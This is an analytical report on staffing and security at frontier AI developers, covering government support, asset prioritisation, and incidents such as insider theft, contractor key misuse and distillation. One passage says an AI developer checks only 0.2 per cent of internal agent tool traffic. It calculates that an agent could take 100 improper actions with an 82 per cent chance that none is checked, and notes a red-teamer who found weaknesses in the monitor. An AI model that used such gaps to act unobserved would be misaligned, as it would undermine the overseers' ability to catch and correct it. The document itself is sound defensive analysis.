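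The NCSC proposes judging each kind of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI company might let an agent disconnect a suspicious laptop on its own, since that affects one employee and the help desk can undo it within minutes. But stopping a training run idles thousands of chips, and going back to an earlier saved version throws away work. A company that lets AI handle only actions like disconnecting a laptop will still need an experienced person on call to decide whether to stop a training run.

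Attackers are already using AI. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were combining cheap models with hacking tools built for red teams. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so more patching and better control of accounts would have helped, with or without AI.

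### Work that still needs people

Vetting officers can have AI compare a candidate's answers with public records and suggest questions, but they still have to conduct the interviews themselves. A former colleague may tell a patient interviewer about a candidate's gambling but leave it off a form, and a frightened employee is more likely to report a threat to someone they trust.

Cameras and software can monitor a corridor but can't stop a person from walking down it. Using AI as the second person in a two-person rule would also change what the rule protects against. The AI could check that a command matches an approved request, but it couldn't physically prevent a technician from pocketing a drive.

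AI can draft the technical specification for a negotiation with a chip maker, but the chip maker will also want to know how many chips the developer will buy and who can commit the money. AI can also estimate the danger of running an unpatched system over a weekend, but an executive has to accept that risk on the company's behalf and lose their job if the decision was reckless.

If AI halved the work of the analysts, data reviewers and vetting officers in the earlier staffing estimate, the total would fall from 258 people to 199. Most of those left would be guards, inspectors, and the engineers and investigators who are hardest to hire. They would spend some of their time supervising AI, since agents with privileged access are another insider risk.

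### The developer's head start

A leading developer is in a much better position than the volunteers in Glasswing. It can use its strongest model on its own systems months before anyone outside gets access, and has the computing power to do so constantly. It also owns much of the code, employs the people who wrote it, and can order them to stop other work and fix it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a small version of this, a two-week effort to find wrong settings on AISI's own research platform using frontier models.

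Developers have a short but useful head start over most attackers in using AI to find vulnerabilities. AISI found that the most capable open-weight model it tested, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Developers also use their models internally before release, so a developer might have most of a year to fix the vulnerabilities its model can find before most attackers can run one as good.

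The developer doesn't have this head start over a state that has a strong model of its own or has already stolen the developer's. Some of the flaws the model finds will also be in chips, firmware or outside software that the developer can't change alone. Gekker and colleagues note that cost, integration and organisational capacity can delay a fix that already exists. The head start helps most if the developer has already decided who will make the repairs and given them the power to interrupt other teams.

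With those arrangements, AI could let a moderately sized team bring ordinary software close to a standard that once required a far larger team. Hacking tools have helped defenders before. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, there were similar fears when easy-to-use attack tools spread in the 2000s. Attackers and defenders both adopted them, and human skill still mattered. The comparison is limited because those tools needed a person to operate them, while GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy without one.

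### Fewer first jobs

Beginners in security usually start with simple alerts, routine patches and basic tests, which are also the easiest tasks to hand to AI. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately but will be short of senior staff five to eight years later. In the earlier training example, cutting the intake from 30 beginners to ten would reduce the number of experts after five years from ten to about three. The fall in US security job adverts this year could have several causes, so it doesn't show that companies have already begun to hire fewer beginners because of AI.

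AI could instead make beginners useful sooner. Chichester said the new models were "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" in the UK government, so staff who could not write an attack themselves may now be able to run one. Glasswing was short of people to check and repair flaws, and a beginner can learn a lot by reproducing a flaw a model found and explaining to an expert why it is dangerous.

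Having AI do part of the security work succeeds only if trainees still do some of the thinking. A trainee who spends two years approving a model's conclusions may never learn to notice when the model is wrong. A team can have trainees investigate a few cases each week before they see the model's answer, then go through the differences with a senior analyst. These reviews take up some of the expert time the model saved.

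## Using government staff and shared teams

Some security work requires government employees, however much a developer spends on its own staff or AI. A company can't legally spy on a foreign intelligence service, wiretap a suspect or arrest anyone, and it can't check a job candidate against the government's intelligence files. Other specialists are needed too rarely for any one company to employ them full-time, but several companies could share them.

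### Jobs a company can't fill alone

The table covers the United States. Its third column lists agencies based on their existing powers and on Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

| Task | What a company lacks | Who could do it | Whom the company still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of planned attacks | The legal power to spy abroad | NSA, CIA, FBI | Cleared staff to receive warnings, engineers to act on them |
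| Background investigations | Intelligence files and some criminal records | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Officers to monitor people after they start |
| Attacks that imitate a top state | Secret hacking tools and practice in using them | NSA, CIA, Cyber Command | Engineers to repair the weaknesses |
| Catching foreign spies | Powers to wiretap, search and arrest | FBI | Investigators who notice odd behaviour |
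| Defence against an armed assault | Enough force, and the legal right to use it | Military or Energy Department guards | Guards for doors and alarms |

Each of these tasks still leaves work for the company. In January 2026, a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Ding stole over 2,000 pages of Google's private AI documents while quietly starting a company in China. Only the government could prosecute him, but an employer is usually better placed to notice someone copying files.

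### Warnings and advice

In the simplest arrangement, agencies tell companies what they know and the companies decide what to do about it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from early 2025, proposed classified briefings like those the government already gives to operators of critical infrastructure. This takes few people, because one intelligence analyst who learns that a foreign service has broken into a supplier can save five developers from each searching for the problem.

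Former officials think the agencies have been slow to do this. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that countering foreign spies "has lagged way behind". He said that after the September 2001 attacks, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

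In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to develop partnerships with companies that want them within 120 days, by early October. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, better protection for data centres, research that companies can't do alone, and help with vetting. The memorandum sets no staff numbers for this work and gives companies no right to demand it.

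On 8 December, the NSA said it was working with AI companies. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" these companies. This is better evidence than an outside expert's guess, though "targeting" could mean anything from a phishing email to an OC5 operation.

A later president can withdraw a memorandum, but Congress can give agencies more lasting duties, often through the annual intelligence authorisation act. In June 2025, House members from both parties proposed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would require the NSA to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states.

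Agencies also publish advice that any company can use. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued guidance on preparing for and managing incidents that involve very advanced AI. Someone at each company still has to put such guidance into practice.

Companies can also warn each other. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could save investigators a lot of repeated work. If one developer turns away a fake applicant, that person can apply to another the same week, and without a warning the second company has to uncover the deception from scratch.

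Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law. They also need to know when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. Until both are clear, a cautious lawyer may delay a warning for days.

Meserole wants to strengthen existing channels before anyone builds new ones. The Cipher Brief piece favours a new information-sharing centre for the AI industry and a lead agency to support it. Meserole runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in the answer, but he has a good point that every new channel needs people to read, check and answer messages. However, a developer outside the Forum can't use its agreement, so the existing channels need to admit more companies.

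### Cleared liaison staff and shared teams

A company can receive a classified warning only if it employs someone cleared to read it. Nevo therefore wants the government to speed up clearances for key people in the industry. A company might need only three or four cleared liaison officers, enough to keep one on call at all times. Clearing only these few is far less disruptive than clearing a whole workforce, and it lets engineers who aren't US citizens keep their jobs.

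A liaison officer may learn that a foreign state can break into a certain network card and be forbidden to tell the engineers why they have to replace it. Agencies can reduce the problem by writing an unclassified version of the warning that lists what to replace and by when, but not how they know. The engineers, and the product manager who has to stop a service for the work, must then take the officer's word that the replacement is necessary, so the officer needs the authority to insist on it.

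Not every company needs such an officer yet. Feith suggests the government offer help in stages, starting with a named counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on insider threats. Stronger obligations would follow only if the company received classified information or sensitive contracts. He points out that the government has no systematic way to notice when a startup becomes important enough for a foreign intelligence service to target. The first stage would therefore need government staff to monitor the industry as well as help companies that ask.

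Shared teams make the most sense for specialists whom each company needs only occasionally. Suppose five developers each need eight weeks of work a year from an expert in the radio signals that computers leak. If each developer hires its own, they must find five of these rare specialists, who would be idle for most of the year. One shared expert could do all 40 weeks of work but could not cover emergencies at two companies in the same week, so the developers might sensibly pay for two.

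A team that tests five developers' defences learns the weaknesses of all five, so a spy on the team would be far more useful to an attacker than a spy at one company. The developers are also rivals and may not want the same people in all their buildings. They could start by using a shared team for work that reveals little about any of them, such as inspecting chips they all buy or reviewing software libraries they all use.

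The government has ordered something similar for software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies, whose staff will coordinate the search for flaws, check which are real and decide which to repair first. That could ease the kind of repair backlog that slowed Project Glasswing. The choice of the Treasury is a little surprising, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that little public information exists about which Treasury offices will lead or how much capacity they have.

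### Binding rules

Offers of help don't do much for a company that has decided not to spend money on security. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how seven American security regimes work in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
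|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from approved developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its own members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the RAND team's judgement, since nobody has tried the first three on AI developers. Enforced standards score highest on security because they cover every high-risk developer and a regulator can set a standard that companies would not adopt voluntarily. They also address the racing problem. If every American developer has to slow down for security, none loses ground to another, although all might lose ground to foreign competitors.

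Enforcement would need an act of Congress and a staff of inspectors. If a regulator followed the nuclear practice of keeping two inspectors at every site, it would need 30 to cover five developers with three sites each. Those developers would also be looking for the 50 people with experience of state attackers that RAND's SL4 benchmark implies. A strict rule could make the shortage worse in its first years, because the regulator and the companies would recruit from the same small group.

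Rules like these can also favour the largest companies, because much of the cost is fixed. In the earlier estimate, a developer with 2,000 employees needed 108 people for guarding, watching and rescreening, or about 5 per cent of its workforce. A developer with 500 employees and the same three sites would still need about 95, or 19 per cent. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity. This is difficult when a small company has a dangerous model, because a foreign state gains as much from stealing its weights as from stealing a large company's. Shared guards and testers would help such a company more than an exemption would.

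### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

For now, the United States has chosen voluntary cooperation. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

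This part of the order covers what a model could do to other people's networks and doesn't provide anyone to defend the developer's own. It does give NSA staff regular contact with the companies, which could make it easier to pass on warnings. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

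De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reported that the White House planned to keep the framework for these reviews confidential. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some test methods should stay classified. But she wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review, how long the review can last and how a company can appeal.

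Secrecy also makes staffing harder, because a company can't hire or train people for a review if it doesn't know what the reviewers will ask for. It can also help companies that already have contacts in Washington. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

She also doubts that cooperation is fully voluntary, since developers may conclude that refusing would harm them more than agreeing. They had seen a recent example in June, when the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for 19 days. A company that depends on an agency for threat warnings and background checks would find it even harder to refuse that agency's next request.

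The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting secrets, which adds to this worry. In early December, news outlets reported that the agency had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The agency didn't say whether this was true, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. Even if the reports were false, a company could reasonably ask for a written agreement on what NSA staff may do with anything they learn while helping it.

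### Government-owned data centres

Nevo's proposal goes furthest. He argues that no existing facility can both run frontier AI at full scale and defend it against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and that companies are unlikely to build one without government support. He wants the government to begin with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Engineers could test the defences and train staff there. The sites could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer realised only after training it how much protection it needed.

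Full-scale data centres would come next. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Very little of that money would go on security staff. $20 billion would pay 1,000 specialists $500,000 a year each for 40 years. Much of the money would buy chips, buildings and power, which developers would have to pay for somewhere anyway. The rest would buy defences that companies have so far chosen not to build. The price therefore supports the view that incentives and hardware limit security at this level at least as much as staffing does.

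Sharing a site would still save a lot of staff. In the earlier estimate, each site needed 20 guards, so five developers with three sites each would need 300. A single shared data centre with five times as many guard posts as an ordinary site would need 100. The developers would keep guards at their offices, which reduces the saving. Agencies could also provide armed protection and counterintelligence officers more easily at a site they own.

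The United States has taken a small step in this direction. In NSPM-11, the White House asked for a plan for high-security advanced computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. The facilities would serve the government's own national security work. Engineers could learn from them how to build similar sites, but they wouldn't protect a company's models unless the company moved its models there.

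A government that owned the buildings would have power over what happened inside them. It could refuse space to a company it disliked, demand access to a model or shut the model down during a dispute. Nevo answers that the sites would give the country an option, and that nobody would have to use them straight away. That is reassuring about the first few years, but after spending tens of billions, officials would be under pressure to fill the buildings, and companies would find it hard to stay out if their competitors had moved in.

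The choice of tenants also affects competition. If only the largest developers get space, taxpayers will be paying for them to have a defence that smaller rivals can't afford. The operators could publish their criteria and reserve some capacity for smaller companies. They would also have to keep the tenants well apart, since an intruder who got through a shared defence could otherwise reach several developers' models.

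### The government's own shortage

Agencies mostly lack the spare staff that all these options require. In its study of hiring for a crisis, LawAI found small groups of specialists at places such as the national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but judged them overextended. Most people with the right skills work at companies, universities and nonprofits.

Even the government's faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and each has a drawback. One lets an agency share the cost of a specialist with the specialist's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies. Another is open to company staff, but they can't do work that the agency's regular employees already do. A third allows a wider range of work but no cost sharing, so specialists may earn far less than they do now.

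Clearances add to the wait. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive compartments can take six months to more than a year. If the government began hiring on the day a thief started sending out a terabyte at 1 megabit per second, its quickest recruits would arrive at about the time the theft finished.

Some candidates would drop out before then. LawAI points to rules on past drug use and to conflicts of interest, since many AI experts own shares or options in their employers and wouldn't want to sell them for a few weeks of public service. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, also cites slow hiring, uncompetitive pay and low prestige.

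The problem also affects the White House's own projects. Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security effort. CISA ran the SILENTSHIELD test, so it has people with the experience that AI companies need in their testers.

LawAI recommends six remedies. Some are fairly cheap, such as listing the experts whom agencies already employ and paying contractors a retainer to be available at short notice. It also recommends creating a new way to hire from private companies, speeding up clearances, and training hiring managers better. The most ambitious remedy is a national reserve of pre-vetted experts. Members would train together and keep their normal jobs, and when the government called them up, they would have protections like those of military reservists.

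The government has begun to act on this idea. NSPM-11 directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts by early October, and Executive Order 14409 directed it to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. Both measures should cost much less than permanently employing hundreds of experts, which LawAI thinks the federal budget couldn't cover.

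A reserve is for emergencies, however. LawAI deliberately left out the staff who prevent attacks, and its reservists wouldn't read a developer's logs every night or run test attacks on its defences every quarter. If several AI companies were attacked at once, each would also want to keep its own experts. A reservist from a company that wasn't attacked could help a victim, but would be looking inside a competitor's systems while holding shares in their own employer. Experts from universities, chip makers and the national laboratories would be especially useful to the reserve, because they could leave their jobs without weakening a developer under attack.

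### When agencies lose the files

Accepting government help also means giving the government information, and it has lost very sensitive files before. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The records included questionnaires in which applicants had described their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. US officials suspected China of the theft.

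If the government had vetted AI researchers before OPM's background-check records were stolen, the thieves would have learned which of them had money troubles or parents in China. The new reserve, which OPM is setting up, creates the same risk. A list of the country's best AI security experts, with their answers to the vetting questions, would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to try to recruit.

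The OPM breach is more than ten years old, and a different agency now runs most background investigations. The breach also doesn't show that companies would protect such files better. OPM held files on millions of people in one place, while a company would hold files on a few thousand. But a company has far fewer defenders than the federal government, and its files would cover the people a spy most wants to know about.

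Agencies can limit the damage from another breach by limiting what they store and where. An agency that checks a candidate for foreign ties could keep the results in its classified systems rather than in the ordinary personnel database. When NSA staff test a model, they could do it on the developer's own machines to avoid creating a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. The executive order requires appropriate safeguards for models that developers share but doesn't specify what they should be. Testing on the developer's premises would require more travel and more escorts, but having one fewer copy to guard is well worth the extra effort.

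## What is left exposed when staff are short

If a developer is still short of defenders after recruiting, using AI and getting government help, someone has to decide which assets get less protection. Published frameworks leave much of that decision to the developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't rank the measures within each security level, because the best order depends on which measures a developer already has.

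### Why the weights come first

The weights are the natural thing to protect first because they form one very large file that a company can keep in a few places. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to store weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack on employees' devices. A similar rule can't protect algorithmic insights, because even if the code is locked down, a thief can still steal a document or get a researcher to talk.

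A thief can work out some of the methods behind a model from its weights, so protecting insights also depends on protecting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which adds measures to those for weights at the same level. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights might protect them to SL4 and its insights only to ISL2.

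Weights come first because an hour spent protecting them usually removes more risk, not because they are worth more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

A technique may also lose its value within a few weeks because rivals discover it or something better replaces it. If a team needs four months to restrict access to a technique that rivals will probably find in three, it should spend the time on something else.

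### What protecting insights would take

The table shows some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level. The last column is an inference about the work these measures create.

| Level | Added for insights | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on key devices | Reading alerts |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; security training | Updating access lists, handling departures |
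| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; formal compartments; behaviour monitoring; no personal devices for AI research | Classifying documents, investigating unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; limits on travel and remote work | Screening people as they leave secure rooms, reviewing publications |
| ISL5 | Work only at approved sites; nobody in more than one top compartment | Running separate facilities and suppliers |

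A small team can implement much of ISL2 and should do some of this work before it finishes securing the weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could get insights through several routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and compromised software libraries. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so closing them often takes little specialist skill. Cancelling a departing employee's access, for example, takes minutes.

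A lack of staff becomes a serious obstacle at ISL3, where people have to label documents, watch what moves between compartments and check that employees follow the rules. Without staff to do this work, sensitive research stays in chat channels and shared folders that much of the company can read. Internal AI tools can make this worse, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal restricted work to any employee who asks the right question.

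ISL4 adds mandatory holidays and job rotation, because irregularities are often discovered when the usual person is away. A team with only one person who understands a system can't easily do either.

### Choosing what seven people should do

Suppose that after staffing its guard posts and alert desks, a company has seven specialists left to reduce its remaining risks. At 1,750 hours each, they can work 12,250 hours a year, but the list of tasks would take 24,000. The team can rank the tasks by

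*V* = *H* × (*b* − *a*) ÷ *t*

where *V* is the harm avoided per 1,000 hours, *H* the harm if someone steals the asset, *b* the chance of theft within a year if the team does nothing, *a* the chance after it has done the work, and *t* the time needed in thousands of hours. All the figures below are invented.

| Asset | Harm if stolen | Chance of theft before | Chance after | Hours | Harm avoided | Per 1,000 hours |
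|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 100 | 30% | 10% | 5,000 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Weights of older models | 20 | 40% | 10% | 2,000 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Supplier systems | 40 | 40% | 25% | 4,000 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic insights | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Training data | 10 | 30% | 20% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.3 |

Working down the table, the team can finish the top three tasks in 11,000 hours. That leaves 1,250 hours for insights, an eighth of the time required, and nothing for training data. If an eighth of the work brings an eighth of the benefit, the team avoids 33 points of harm.

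A team that started with the largest expected loss would instead protect insights first, because their expected loss is 40 points (80 × 50 per cent), compared with 30 for the current weights. Spending 10,000 hours on insights would avoid 8 points, and spending the other 2,250 hours on the weights would avoid 9. The total would be 17 points, about half of what the team could have avoided.

Doubling the team to 14 people would cover the whole list, but it would raise the harm avoided only from 33 points to 41. The expected loss would still be 56 points, compared with 97 with no work, and insights would account for 32 of the 56. In this example, extra staff do little to protect insights because the work only slightly reduces the chance of theft.

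If compartments cut the chance of losing insights to 20 per cent, rather than the assumed 40, the work would avoid 2.4 points per 1,000 hours and rank above supplier systems. A company should therefore test compartments on one research team before deciding whether to extend them to everyone.

The second row covers only models that newer ones have replaced. A forgotten copy of the current model is as valuable to a thief as the original. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of getting the guarded copy and an independent 40 per cent chance of getting a forgotten one, the chance of getting at least one is 46 per cent. Finding and deleting extra copies of the current model therefore belongs in the top row.

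Training data comes last because much of it is public or available to buy. A company that also feared sabotage would rank it higher. The team should redo the ranking from time to time, since a state that finds the weights well guarded may turn to a supplier instead.

### Systems missing from the list

Ranking systems doesn't help protect one that nobody thought to include. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company later found that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

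A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other similar problems were now more likely. It also acknowledged that before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

A spy could have used the same gap, though this incident wasn't a theft. One engineer might have found the gap quickly by checking whether the filters were running, but more staff would have helped only if someone had told them to check.

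Even systems on the list may get very little attention. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second such report, reports that Anthropic uses software to check all of some kinds of output from its internal AI agents, but only 0.2 per cent of a broad category of other internal traffic in which models use tools. Researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from its models all occurred in the traffic checked at the 0.2 per cent rate.

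At that rate, if the software picks actions at random, an agent could take 100 improper actions and still have an 82 per cent chance that the software checked none of them. Checking more traffic takes computing power as well as reviewers, so hiring alone wouldn't be enough, though extra expert time would still help. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

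### Where the leading developers stand

Outside estimates of developers' security have improved only a little in almost three years. Ladish put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 in February 2024. That June, *The Washington Times* (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, which advises US agencies, had met staff at some leading developers and found very weak protection against espionage there. The *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

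The summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), an article about the *Financial Times* report, puts OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3, while the article itself puts them at or below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level.

Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. An outside assessor could miss a good internal defence, or give a company credit for one that doesn't work.

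*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* supports a rating near SL3. In it, the company says it designed its current protection for weights to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. It adds that no leading developer can yet stop either of these last two groups. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, even a senior researcher, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders is consistent with Rosen's view that Anthropic hasn't fully reached SL3.

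Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data, an approved list of programs, and hourly identity checks for powerful cloud accounts. But it redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so readers can't tell how complete any given protection is.

Former officials attribute the gap only partly to staffing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe. "The labs could do a lot more," she said, and she wants the government to require them to. Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, which could slow development.

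Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers to benefit from better AI faster than defences improve. It also points out that blocking easier ways to copy a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

### Stolen documents and conversations

The known thefts from developers have mostly involved material that a short-staffed team would treat as a lower priority than the weights. Leon Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took documents that described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, according to the US indictment. He was not charged with stealing model weights. He copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

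The uploads went on for about a year. Google found them only after it learned that Ding had presented his own company at an event in Beijing, which led investigators to search his past network activity. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China, making it look as if he was at work.

More insider-threat investigators could plausibly have caught Ding sooner, because the evidence was already in Google's records. They might still have missed the first documents he copied, since he disguised the copying. Google has a large and highly regarded security team, so its size probably mattered less than how many of its staff were looking for insiders.

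Internal messages can be as useful to a thief as documents. Attack Surface AI describes a 2023 breach in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. With more analysts, OpenAI might have noticed the intruder, but moving sensitive discussions into a restricted channel would have limited the loss even if it hadn't.

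The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device pleaded not guilty. According to TechSpot, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The device may still have picked up valuable plans or techniques, because executives can discuss them without opening a file.

More staff could shorten how long such a device stays hidden. RAND's SL3 calls for a sweep about once a month, so a device planted at a random time would stay in place for about two weeks on average, assuming the sweep always finds it. Weekly sweeps would cut that to three or four days. If two people need an hour to sweep each of 20 rooms, weekly sweeps would take 2,080 staff hours a year, a little more than one full-time job, compared with 480 for monthly sweeps. A company with few sweepers could hold its most sensitive meetings in two or three rooms and sweep only those every week.

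### Ways in through suppliers

Anthropic's August report appears to cover the April 2026 breach in which outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was accessible this way for about two weeks.

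The contractors could use the model, but nobody took its weights, reached customer data or got into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of discovering it.

This quick response suggests that Anthropic had enough people to deal with the breach once it knew, but it learned of the breach from an outside tip. Someone responsible for vendors' systems could plausibly have prevented the breach by restricting each key to the models its users needed, or caught it by checking which models those users were using. That person would probably have helped more than another engineer guarding the weights.

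In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet, Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or customer conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

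More staff could plausibly have prevented this breach by reviewing the outside software and removing what the company didn't need. They would also have had to watch at night, since an attack that takes less than 12 hours can start and finish while everyone is at home.

A foreign intelligence service could use salary records and internal messages to find an unhappy or poorly paid employee with access to the weights. A team that ranked assets only by direct harm would probably put salary records near the bottom. The company should give higher priority to files that could help someone recruit its staff.

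Outside researchers can find weaknesses that a busy security team has missed. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a bug-hunting effort that used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's. A company still needs staff to confirm and fix what such researchers find, and clear rules against taking more data than is needed to show that a weakness exists.

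### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. In distillation, engineers send a model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Companies often distill their own models, and the dispute is over companies that distill someone else's in breach of the terms of use.

In a September 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

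The companies obtained answers and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. The agencies don't accuse them of taking weights or source code in these campaigns. The companies copied skills that included software engineering, mathematics and legal work. The agencies say distillation made the companies' own models much cheaper and quicker to develop.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong.

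The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give new methods more credit for DeepSeek's progress, so the answers it copied may explain only part of it.

Anthropic has similarly accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it shares intelligence with authorities.

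More staff would probably have limited the copying but not stopped it. Analysts can look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, or subscriptions that many people seem to share. But according to the agencies, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers, hid behind resellers and switched routes automatically when blocked. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, which would look like ordinary use if divided among 500 accounts at 20 each.

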